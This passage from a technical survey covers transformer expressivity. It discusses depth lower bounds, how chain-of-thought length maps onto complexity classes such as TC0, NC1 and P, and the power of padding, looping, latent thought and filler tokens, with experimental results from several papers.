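Layers and rounds therefore correspond up to a constant factor, although each translation requires more memory or machines. It is widely conjectured that MPC needs on the order of log n rounds to tell one cycle of n vertices from two cycles of n/2 vertices. If so, transformers whose vectors are much shorter than the input need logarithmic depth for graph connectivity. Under the same conjecture, k-hop induction needs depth proportional to log k if k grows as a power of n, up to √n, and the vectors are shorter than k. The doubling construction is then optimal up to a constant factor. This limit, like the one on five cups, depends on an unproved conjecture.

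### An unconditional bound for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit for any fixed number of layers with no conjecture at all. Their task is also a chain of lookups, but with an obstacle to doubling. The prompt contains a series of tables, with the table for the last step first, and ends with a token that holds a list of keys. Each step looks up the previous result together with the next key in the next table:

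result(ℓ + 1) = table(ℓ + 1)[key(ℓ), result(ℓ)]

In k-hop induction, a position in the middle of the text can compute where its own pointer leads before the query appears. Earlier positions can't do this here because the next lookup needs a key that appears only at the end of the prompt, where causal masking prevents them from reading it. Storing an answer for every possible key would take too much space. Only the last position can read the keys, so it has to follow the chain one lookup at a time.

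The theorem shows that an L-layer transformer with causal masking fails at a chain of L lookups if its width (H·d·p) is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). With one more layer, a width that grows as a power of log n is enough. This is the first proof that, for every fixed L, some task needs far less width with one extra layer.

The proof replaces Alice and Bob with a line of players, one for each table and two for the end of the prompt. In each layer, a player can collect messages from the players before it in the prompt. Chen and colleagues construct, layer by layer, a large set of tables that the later players cannot tell apart using the messages they have received. After L layers, the set still contains two versions of the final table that require different answers, and the last player has received the same messages for both.

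This argument depends on causal masking. The early players receive no information from the later ones, so they cannot choose messages that favour the entries the keys will select. Without masking, the early positions could read the keys in the first layer and start combining tables in parallel, so about log L layers would be enough.

The bound is numerically very weak. For two layers, it covers widths only up to n^(1/256), so ruling out a model with a width of just 1,000 would take a prompt of 10^768 tokens. The example layer above has a width of about 65,000. The theorem therefore does not establish how many layers a deployed model needs for such a chain, and there is no lower bound to compare with the 73 layers that suffice for five cups and 128,000 moves.

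### Two layers or three without masking

For models without causal masking, it is unknown even whether three layers can do more than two. Chen and colleagues show that the circuit barrier Kolaitis and Sengupta warn of applies to any proof that some easy task needs width n^ε, for a constant ε above 0. The best current bounds show only that threshold circuits need slightly more than n wires for such a task, while simulating a single attention layer already takes about n² wires.

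Barcelo and colleagues propose the compositional indexing problem as a candidate task for separating two-layer transformers from three-layer ones. The input is a string of 2N bits followed by N indices, each a number from 1 to 2N. The model must select the bits at those indices, split the selection into two halves, and compute the inner product of the halves modulo 2. That is, it multiplies each bit in the first half by the corresponding bit in the second half and decides whether the sum of the products is odd.

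With N = 4, let x be 10110010 and let the indices be 3, 6, 1 and 7. The selected bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the halves are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 1 = 0, and their sum is odd, so the answer is 1. Changing the third bit of x to 0 would change the answer to 0.

According to Barcelo and colleagues, a transformer can do this task with three layers and a width proportional to log N, or with two layers and a width proportional to N. A natural way to use three layers is to fetch the selected bits in the first, bring each pair together in the second, and add up the products in the third. As of the report on the July 2025 seminar, nobody knew whether two layers are enough when the width is much smaller than N.

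One obvious two-layer strategy fails. It uses the first layer to fetch both bits of each pair, so that the second only has to add up the products. A narrow first layer can't do this, because a position that holds one index can fetch the bit for that index but not the bit for any other. If the first layer fetches only single bits, the second must compute the plain inner product, which is too hard for one narrow layer. A complete proof would also have to show that no other use of the first layer helps, such as mixing information from many positions into a form the second layer can decode. The two-party argument can't prove this, because after the first layer both parties' vectors depend on the whole input.

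Barcelo and colleagues also considered Karchmer–Wigderson games, a technique for proving that Boolean circuits must be deep. One player gets an input for which the answer is yes, the other gets an input for which it is no, and they must find a position where the two inputs differ. They can find one by working back from the circuit's output gate. If each gate has two inputs, the players need to exchange only one bit per level to choose which of them to follow, so a game that needs many bits implies a deep circuit. A softmax head reads every position at once, so a step back through a transformer layer is no longer limited to a small, fixed number of bits. Much of the method's success has also been with monotone circuits, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, and transformers don't have this property.

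A proof that two layers need a width growing faster than log N would separate two layers from three. A width of log N is much smaller than n^ε, so the barrier that Chen and colleagues describe would not necessarily apply to such a proof. A two-layer construction of width log N would instead eliminate the candidate, and its first layer would have to do something other than look up bits.

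## The length of the chain of thought as a computational resource

A trained model has a fixed number of layers, but it can write more tokens when the input is longer. Theorists therefore treat the length of the chain of thought (CoT) as a resource, like the running time of an ordinary program, and ask how fast it must grow with the input length n.

CoT[t(n)] is the class of yes-or-no problems that a transformer with one fixed set of weights can solve by writing on the order of t(n) tokens before its answer. Constant factors are ignored, so problems solved with n/2 tokens and problems solved with 10n tokens both belong to CoT[n]. The model always writes the most probable next token, so the same input produces the same chain. Its vocabulary doesn't grow with n. Log precision now means a number of bits proportional to log(n + t(n)), because the model must distinguish positions in its own chain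 as well as in the input.

### One written arrangement per move

A model can track five cups by writing down the arrangement after every move. For the eight swaps that took three rounds of pairwise combination, starting from ABCDE, the chain is:

BACDE, BCADE, BCDAE, BCDEA, CBDEA, CDBEA, CDEBA, DCEBA

Each arrangement is one token, so the vocabulary needs 120 of them. The model then outputs one more token to indicate whether the cups are back in their original order. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that the same method works for every finite automaton and takes n + 1 tokens for an input of length n. For 128,000 moves, the model needs 128,001 sequential forward passes, but the number of layers stays fixed.

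To write the sixth arrangement, the model needs the fifth arrangement, which is the token it has just read, and the sixth swap, which is earlier in the input. Once it has both, the feedforward block can look up the result in a table of 480 entries (120 arrangements times four possible swaps). Finding the right swap is harder. The model has to count how many arrangements it has written and match this count to a position in the input. But attention returns averages, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/50 at position 50.

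Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. The model pairs each fraction with 1/i, where i is the position, which gives (0.3, 0.1) at position 10 and (0.06, 0.02) at position 50. Both vectors point in the same direction, so they become identical when layer normalisation scales them to length 1. Their dot product is then 1, while vectors for different counts have a lower dot product. A hard-attention head can therefore find the matching position.

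Small models can learn to write such chains. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained transformers, mostly with four layers, on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote the running result after each move solved every tested length, from 8 to 128 moves, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain succeeded only on inputs short enough for their depth. Among models trained to write chains of different lengths, only those that wrote one step per move solved the task. This last result concerns training rather than expressivity, since a model with a few more layers could combine two moves at a time and write half as many arrangements.

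### Simulating a Turing machine

A finite automaton's only memory is its current state. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, also has a tape of cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed rule uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the next state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves. The tape can grow with the input, so it does not fit into a fixed-length vector.

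Merrill and Sabharwal spread the tape over the chain instead. Each token records what changed in one step: the new state, the symbol written and the move. The model produces the next token in three stages:

1. An attention head averages all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. This gives the current head position as a fraction, which the layer-norm hash can compare with positions at earlier steps.
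2. Another attention head finds the most recent step at which the machine was at this position and retrieves the symbol it wrote there. If there was no such step, the cell is still blank. (The input is on a separate read-only tape, which the model looks up directly.)
3. The feedforward block applies the machine's rule to the state and the symbol, and the model writes the result as the next token.

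Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote Y, so it now reads Y. Barcelo and colleagues describe this lookup as an induction head.

Simulating each step of a Turing machine takes one token, so CoT[t(n)] contains every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps. The vocabulary depends on the machine but not on n, and log precision is enough for any polynomial running time. The proof assumes that attention splits equally among the highest-scoring positions, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that a layer can normalise a chosen part of its vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with log precision can also simulate any Turing machine if their chains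 of thought have no length limit.

A Turing machine can simulate the transformer in turn. It runs n + t(n) forward passes, and in each one it compares the current position with up to n + t(n) others. The simulation therefore takes about (n + t(n))² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### From logarithmic to polynomial length

The two simulations together show that transformers with chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P. A transformer can carry out every polynomial-time computation in a chain of polynomial length, and a computer can run every such chain in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

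A chain of linear length is enough to solve NC1-complete problems, such as tracking five cups as they are shuffled or evaluating a Boolean formula, so it extends what the model can do if TC0 and NC1 differ. A computer can simulate a linear chain in roughly n² steps, so such a chain can't recognise every context-free language unless there is a parsing algorithm that fast. The best known general algorithms take about n^2.37 steps.

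Chains of logarithmic length keep the model inside TC0. The proof, which Barcelo and colleagues credit to Li and colleagues (2024), builds a circuit that tries every possible chain at once. With a vocabulary of two tokens and n = 1,024, a chain of log₂ n = 10 tokens has only 1,024 possible forms. For each one, the circuit checks whether the transformer would produce each token given the ones before it. These checks can run in parallel because each candidate chain already supplies the earlier tokens. Exactly one chain passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs the answer at its end. A larger vocabulary or a constant multiple of log n tokens raises the number of candidates, but only to a higher power of n.

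Despite this result, a logarithmic chain could still be useful, since a single forward pass may be unable to solve some problems in TC0. But Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem on which such a short chain would help.

These comparisons leave open whether a transformer can solve more problems with n² tokens than with n. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that it can, and that even n^1.01 tokens are enough to solve a problem that n tokens can't. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. It starts from the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Translating chains of thought into Turing machine steps and back adds overhead, so the theorem alone separates only n tokens from about n⁹. To narrow this gap, the paper shows that if n and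 n^1.01 tokens were enough for the same problems, then so would be n^1.01 and n^1.02 tokens. Repeating this step would eventually imply that n⁹ tokens solve no more problems than n, which contradicts the separation already proved. The proof doesn't identify a familiar task that needs the extra tokens.

| Length of chain | What is known |
|---|---|
| None | Inside TC0 |
| log n | Inside TC0 |
| (log n)^k, for k above 1 | Unknown whether it goes beyond TC0 |
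| n^(1/c), for any constant c | Contains some P-complete problems |
| n | Contains NC1-complete problems such as five cups; computable in about n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |

### Chains shorter than the input

The entry for n^(1/c) suggests, surprisingly, that a chain of length √n, or even n^(1/100), can solve some of the hardest problems in P. This works because filler counts toward the input length n. A cup problem with 100 moves followed by 10,000 meaningless symbols has an input length of 10,100, but the model can ignore the filler and write its usual 101 tokens, which is about √n. With 100^c filler symbols, the same 101 tokens would be about n^(1/c).

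Barcelo and colleagues apply the trick to a P-complete problem, meaning a problem in P that every other problem in P can be translated into by a simple procedure. Adding a polynomial amount of filler is also a simple procedure, so the padded problem is still P-complete. Unless TC0 equals P, this rules out any general theorem that chains of length √n can't solve problems outside TC0. But the trick doesn't shorten any computation. The 100 moves still take as many written steps as before, and the result doesn't help with a real task in which all n symbols are moves.

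Le and colleagues also use filler, but in their proof the model receives an input without filler and has to write the filler as part of its chain. The chain must then be at least as long as the input, so their theorem does not cover shorter chains.

Some less artificial tasks have short chains. In pointer chasing, the model receives a table of n numbers, starts at entry 1 and follows the table for k steps. In the table (3, 5, 4, 2, 1), entry 1 leads to entry 3, which leads to entry 4, which leads to entry 2. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, point out that one token per step is enough, so following √n pointers takes √n tokens. Most of the table goes unused here too, but the model can't determine in advance which entries it will need.

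Much less is known about polylogarithmic chains, whose length is a power of log n, such as (log n)². The circuit that tries every chain becomes too large. For n = 1,024 and two possible tokens, a chain of length (log n)² = 100 can take 2^100 forms. Padding the input with filler doesn't work either, because making a chain of length m polylogarithmic in the input length would take more than a polynomial amount of filler. Transformers with polylogarithmic chains cannot solve P-complete problems unless every problem in P has a highly parallel solution, since a polylogarithmic number of forward passes amounts to a circuit of polylogarithmic depth. Nobody knows whether these transformers can track five cups as they are shuffled.

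Pairwise combination takes only log n rounds, so a chain of (log n)² tokens provides more than enough forward passes. But the first round produces n/2 rearrangements, and the chain can record only about (log n)² bits. Barcelo and colleagues suggest studying a variant in which the model writes many tokens at once in each step. This would remove the bottleneck while keeping the number of steps small.

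One example of a useful polylogarithmic chain is adding n numbers of log n bits each, which no known transformer of fixed depth and fixed vector length can do in one forward pass. The model first reduces the problem to adding about log n numbers, for example by counting the 1s in each binary column. To add 3, 1, 2 and 3, or 11, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, it counts three 1s in the right column and three in the left, so the total is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9. With 1,024 numbers of 10 bits, attention can count the 1s in all ten columns, and the model then adds the ten results one after another. Each running total has at most 20 bits, so the chain needs about 200 tokens. In general, the length grows as (log n)². This addition problem is in TC0, so the example doesn't show that such chains can solve problems outside TC0, but it may show that they can solve problems that a single forward pass can't.

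### Tasks that need a long chain

The results above concern what a chain of a given length can do. Proving that a task needs a long chain requires ruling out every shorter one, including chains that look nothing like the steps a person would write. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for hard attention.

For PARITY, a hard-attention transformer provably needs a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input length n, so writing the running parity after every bit is optimal up to a constant factor. Proving this takes more than observing that every bit matters and each head reads only one position, because both are also true when checking that a string contains only 1s, which hard attention can do without a chain. The whole input determines which position a head reads, so the proof has to account for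 more than the symbol at that position.

The first stage of the proof follows Hahn and fixes a small share of the input, after which each vector depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols. Fixing those determines the first token of the chain, fixing a constant number more determines the second, and so on. Suppose that 900,000 bits are free after the first stage and that determining each token requires fixing another 100. A chain of 8,000 tokens then leaves 100,000 bits free, although the answer is already fixed. This is impossible for PARITY, because changing any free bit would change the answer.

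The same argument covers MAJORITY. Amiri and colleagues also prove linear bounds for finding the median of a list, computing the middle digit of a product, and deciding whether a directed graph contains a path between two given vertices. They find that regular languages in AC0 need no chain, while all others, including the one for five cups, need a chain of linear length. For each bound, they construct a chain that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The chain for multiplication uses a Fourier transform and has length n log n, much shorter than the n² steps of the schoolbook method.

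The bounds hold even if the weights change with input length and the vocabulary is unlimited, provided that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed. But they concern only the worst input of each length, so a shorter chain could still give the right answer on most inputs. They also depend entirely on hard attention.

Amiri and colleagues tested the prediction for PARITY by training ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with parts of the chain removed. The models still succeeded when the chain contained every third running parity, but not when it was much sparser. This fits a linear bound, though it shows only which chains the models could learn to use.

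Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different restriction, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model. Wherever the text is cut in two, the later part can receive only a summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of individual tokens from it. The summary has a fixed number of bits and can't depend on what comes after the cut. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited.

As in the argument with Alice and Bob, some inputs need different answers even though their earlier parts have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues choose these inputs so that the model also reads the same individual tokens at every step of its chain. The model then writes the same chain for both inputs and gets one of them wrong. They use this argument to prove that three tasks need a chain of linear length: MAJORITY, finding a path in a directed graph, and deciding whether a list contains two numbers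 that, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number m. The proof requires a limited vocabulary, because otherwise a single token could store the whole count of 1s.

PARITY needs no chain in this model, because one bit is enough to summarise the earlier part of the input. The five-cup problem needs none either, because seven bits can record any of the 120 arrangements. The BAPO model therefore doesn't measure depth, and depth was the reason for writing out the arrangements.

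| Task | Hard attention | BAPO | Attention that averages, log precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Linear | Between n and n log n | No chain needed |
| PARITY | Linear | No chain needed | No chain needed |
| Five cups | Linear | No chain needed | More than log n if TC0 ≠ NC1; n + 1 is enough |

The last column is closest to real models, and it contradicts the linear bounds for two of the three tasks. The three-line C-RASP program for MAJORITY compiles into a softmax transformer that writes nothing before its answer. The bounds of Tomlinson and colleagues therefore depend on the premise that a real model can't use so much information accurately while it produces one token. This premise has some support, since the influence of a single symbol shrinks as the input grows.

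Their experiments also give it some support. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on instances of their three tasks with sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the size increased. With reasoning, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size. However, the number of tokens a model writes is only an upper limit on the number it needs. When the researchers switched off internal reasoning and asked GPT-5.2 to show its working in exactly 200 words, it still solved the path task and the number-matching task almost perfectly at size 101, although 50 or 100 words were too few. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on MAJORITY at that size and was right only about three-quarters of the time.

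### The missing bound for softmax attention

For softmax attention, tracking the arrangement of five cups through n moves is a better test than MAJORITY or PARITY. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain of thought of O(log n) tokens is too short for this task, while writing out every arrangement takes n + 1 tokens. No known result rules out a chain of length √n, which would be 358 tokens for 128,000 moves.

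The hard-attention proof doesn't carry over to softmax attention, because a softmax head averages over all positions, so fixing some of the symbols can't stop it from attending to the others. Communication arguments give bounds for single-layer models, according to Amiri and colleagues, but are much harder to apply to deeper ones.

Trying every chain in parallel can't close the gap either. For chains of length √n, this gives a constant-depth circuit whose size is exponential in √n, and a circuit of that size can track five cups by itself. It can try every possible arrangement of the cups after each block of √n moves, then check each block by trying every arrangement within it. A proof that chains of length √n are too short for this task would have to use more about transformers than the fact that each forward pass is in TC0.

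A lower bound on a problem's running time also gives a lower bound on the length of the chain it needs. Since a computer can simulate a chain in about (n + t(n))² steps, a problem that takes at least n⁴ steps needs a chain of roughly n² tokens. But as Tomlinson and colleagues note, hardly anyone has proved that a specific problem in P needs more than linear time. An unconditional bound for the five-cups problem would also have to show that a single forward pass can't solve it, which is an open problem.

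Softmax attention can in theory solve some of the tasks Amiri and colleagues study without a chain. They ask whether a more realistic model could solve any of these tasks with a sublinear chain that training can find. A negative answer would need a theory of learnability as well as expressivity.

Bounds of this kind matter for attempts to compress reasoning. Developers fine-tune models on shortened chains or reward them for brevity, and they usually report the saving as a percentage on a fixed benchmark. A linear lower bound would be compatible with a saving of 30%, or even 90%, at every input length, but a fixed budget of, say, 2,000 tokens would eventually fail as inputs got longer. The benchmarks don't usually vary problem size, so they can't distinguish a proportional saving from a fixed budget. Even a proven bound would apply only to written tokens, leaving open what a model could do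 with outside tools or with intermediate steps in the form of vectors.

A proof that softmax transformers need at least n^ε chain-of-thought tokens to track five cups, for some constant ε > 0, would establish the first such lower bound for a realistic type of attention. Researchers could reasonably assume in the proof that TC0 and NC1 differ. A construction with √n tokens would instead show that a model can track the cups without writing down most of the intermediate arrangements, and researchers could then test whether models learn this method in training.

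## Extra computation without readable text: padding, looping and latent thought

A lower bound on the length of a chain of thought (CoT) applies only to written tokens, but a model can do extra computation without writing readable text. Padding appends blank tokens to the input, so the model can work on more vectors in parallel. Looping repeats a block of layers, so the model can carry out more steps in sequence. Latent thought feeds a vector from the last layer back into the first, whereas ordinary generation feeds back only a token.

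### One blank token for each pair of positions

Blank tokens carry no information, but each has its own vector, which the model can use as working space. The blanks are the same for every input, so the model processes them all in one forward pass.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof uses logical formulas about positions in the input. For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, the model gets n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables.

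Take the string 1101 and the statement "for every position i there is another position j with the same symbol". There are two variables and four positions, so the model gets 16 padding tokens, one for each pair (i, j). It then works in three stages:

1. Each padding token looks up the symbols at its two positions and records 1 if the positions differ and the symbols match, and 0 otherwise.
2. An attention head averages these records over the four tokens that share the same i. The average is 2/4 for positions 1, 2 and 4, and 0 for position 3, which holds the only 0. Any average above 1/8 means that a matching position exists.
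3. Another head averages the four resulting answers, which gives 3/4. "Every" requires more than 7/8, so the statement is false.

A majority statement works the same way, with a threshold of 1/2. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, not on n. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that such formulas, with majorities taken over pairs of positions, define exactly the problems in TC0.

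Because a padded transformer stays inside TC0, it still can't track five cups through n moves unless TC0 equals NC1.

Padding lets a causally masked model simulate an unmasked one. With n blanks for every layer, each block of n blanks can attend to the whole previous block. This removes the obstacle behind Chen and colleagues' unconditional bound, which relies on early positions being unable to attend to the keys at the end of the prompt.

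### Which assumptions matter

Merrill and Sabharwal assume log precision and attention that splits equally among the highest-scoring positions. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, find that the type of attention doesn't matter. Softmax attention gives the same class, as do wider vectors and higher precision. But a constant number of bits per number limits the model to AC0, as it does without padding, even if the vectors are very wide. These results assume that each vector has at least about log n bits in total, the number needed to tell n positions apart.

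For softmax, the result also allows the model's parameters to change with input length, as long as a simple procedure computes them. To pick out one position, a softmax head has to focus more sharply as the input grows. It remains unclear whether a softmax model with one fixed set of weights can do everything the idealised version can.

Svete and colleagues conjecture that realistic models without padding fall short of TC0. An attention layer compares about n² pairs of positions, while a problem in TC0 may need a circuit with n³ or n¹⁰ gates. The conjecture is conditional because nobody has ruled out that circuits of some fixed polynomial size are enough for all of TC0. Existing constructions also don't show the minimum padding a particular task needs.

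### Looping and the class NC

A transformer that repeats a block of layers about log n times can recognise any regular language, including the one for five cups. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if the transformer also has polynomial padding, (log n)^d repetitions let it solve exactly the problems in TC^d, for d of at least 1. TC^d is the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve with depth proportional to (log n)^d.

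The proof starts from graph connectivity, which a padded transformer can solve in about log n loops. Many other computations reduce to connectivity, including building a description of the right circuit from an input. The transformer writes this description in its padding tokens and then evaluates the circuit, roughly one level of gates per loop.

The classes TC^d for all d together make up NC, the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, a long chain of thought can solve some problems that polylogarithmic looping cannot, however much padding the model gets.

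| Extra computation | Yes-or-no problems solved |
|---|---|
| Polynomial padding | Exactly TC0 |
| Polynomial padding and (log n)^d loops | Exactly TC^d |
| Polynomial padding and polylogarithmic looping | Exactly NC |
| Chain of thought of polynomial length | Exactly P |

### Chain of thought against latent thought

In 2024 Hao and colleagues proposed Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which feeds the model's last vector back in as its next input. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a written token. For example, a single vector could represent several possible paths at once when the model is searching a graph.

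In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare such models with ordinary chains of thought. They count looped transformers as latent thought too, because these also reason in vectors. They represent a problem as a graph of small computations, each of which may use earlier results. A chain of thought can solve the problem with about one token per computation. Latent thought can compute a whole level of the graph at once, so it needs only about one iteration per level. To track five cups through 128,000 moves, a chain of thought would use about 128,000 tokens, and latent thought would use about 17 iterations.

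This construction allows a different model for each input length, with vectors that grow polynomially in n. The first round of pairwise combination produces 64,000 rearrangements. At seven bits each, they take 448,000 bits, about seven times what the vector above can hold. A looped transformer can spread the results over its positions, so it doesn't have this problem.

Xu and Sato prove that (log n)^k iterations of latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while a chain of thought with (log n)^k tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). To prove the second claim, they cut the chain into segments of log n tokens. A constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate each segment by trying every possible token sequence, so the whole chain takes only (log n)^(k−1) such circuits in a row. If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, latent thought can solve more yes-or-no problems than a chain of thought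 with the same number of steps. With polynomially many steps, this advantage disappears because both can solve every problem in P.

Chain of thought has an advantage over latent thought because a model can choose its tokens at random. This helps with tasks such as estimating how many true/false assignments satisfy a formula like (a AND b) OR (c AND NOT d), but with hundreds of variables. An efficient method does this by sampling assignments at random, and no equally good deterministic method is known. A chain of thought can carry out the random method, while latent thought as Xu and Sato define it involves no randomness until the output token. Their result separating the two assumes that some counting problems of this kind have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones.

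This advantage comes from randomness, not from words. The theorem would not apply to a latent model that added random noise to its vectors or sampled tokens alongside them.

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task and input size | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 CoT steps | 64 CoT steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing group elements, 64 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
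| Graph connectivity, 32 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic, 32/16 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance, 32/16 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models needed far fewer steps, but each step takes more computation, because a loop recomputes the vector at every position while a step of a chain of thought computes only one new position. On the first task, the looped model succeeded with six loops, or 6 × 64 = 384 position updates. A chain of 32 tokens takes 64 + 32 = 96, a quarter as many. Xu and Sato defend counting steps on the grounds that the two kinds of step take similar time on modern hardware, where reading from memory slows down a chain of thought. That is a reasonable argument about waiting time, but it doesn't show that looping takes less computation. The table also provides no evidence for Coconut, which Xu and Sato left out because looped models were easier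 to train.

### Filler tokens in pretrained models

Developers can test padding on an unmodified model by putting meaningless text in the prompt. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, count any text as filler if it takes minimal computation to produce, such as "lorem ipsum" or the question repeated back to the user. They cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but they warn against assuming that larger models would also fail to benefit.

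Some later models do benefit from filler tokens. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested models on fairly easy competition maths problems, which they had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) got 45% right without filler and 51% when the prompt contained filler such as "1 2 3 ...". A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

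Removing the sentence that explained the filler barely changed the result, which stayed at 50.4%. This suggests that the wording of the prompt was not what made the model perform better, though the numbers in the filler could still act as some kind of cue. Repeating the problem may also help because the second copy can attend to the whole of the first, much as blocks of padding do in the masking proof. Neither the filler result nor the repetition result shows what the model computes at the extra positions.

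The gain is also small next to what written reasoning adds. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimates that, without a chain of thought, Opus 4.5 solves half of the maths problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes. (The human times are the model's own estimates.)

### Replacing the written chain

Training Coconut is harder than prompting with filler. In ordinary training, a model can process every position of a text in parallel because all the tokens are known in advance, but a Coconut vector isn't known until the model has computed the one before it. So the training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces more of it with vectors. According to *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), methods that reason in continuous vectors still perform worse than written chains of thought.

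Ramji and colleagues' method, abstract chain of thought, still uses discrete tokens, but they have no readable meaning. They add 64 new tokens to an existing model's vocabulary and let it write a string of up to 128 of them before its response. During part of the training, the model sees the problem, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the abstract tokens. They then train the model to produce abstract tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, they use reinforcement learning to reward strings that lead to good responses.

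This is as expressive as an ordinary chain of thought, although nobody can read it, and every token still adds a full forward pass to the longest possible serial computation.

The following results are for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Both versions had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The token counts are averages and include the response.

| Benchmark | Written CoT: score | Tokens | Abstract CoT: score | Tokens |
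|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

The scores are close. In the last row, the model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens on AIME must be ordinary text in the response. On these hardest problems, the abstract tokens seem to have shortened the written reasoning without replacing it. The original model scored 23.3 on the same test before this training, so neither method gained as much as one problem out of 30.

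The order of the abstract tokens matters to some extent, since shuffling them lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6 to 82.8. Stopping after 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6. Ramji and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 128 identical pause tokens, which scored 78.6, below the original model's 82.4. They conclude that pause tokens are ineffective unless they are also part of pretraining. But the original model wrote 1,205 tokens on average, while the pause model wrote about 14 besides the pauses. A fair test would compare the pause model with a model that answers as briefly without pauses.

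### Adding a vector to each written token

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written chain and adds a second channel next to it. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, the next input combines the token the model has just written with the last-layer vector from which it chose that token:

x(t) = W_H h(t − 1) ⊙ σ(W_G e(t))

Here h(t − 1) is the previous last-layer vector, e(t) is the embedding of the new token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each generated token.

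To train in parallel, Wang and colleagues first run the whole text through the model. They then shift the last-layer vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run the model again. Each extra pass takes a lot of compute, so they use only one pass for the first 75% of pretraining. Adding only two-pass training after that made the feedback unstable over many steps, but replacing a small part of it with three-pass training removed the instability. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) avoids extra passes by computing the vectors in advance from another model's next-token predictions. The model being trained learns to predict the next vector as well as the next token. These vectors describe likely continuations, so predicting them may not teach the model to store intermediate results.

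Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters. The table compares their largest run, on 400 billion tokens, with standard transformers after instruction tuning.

| Benchmark | Feedback off | Feedback on | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
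| MBPP (coding) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

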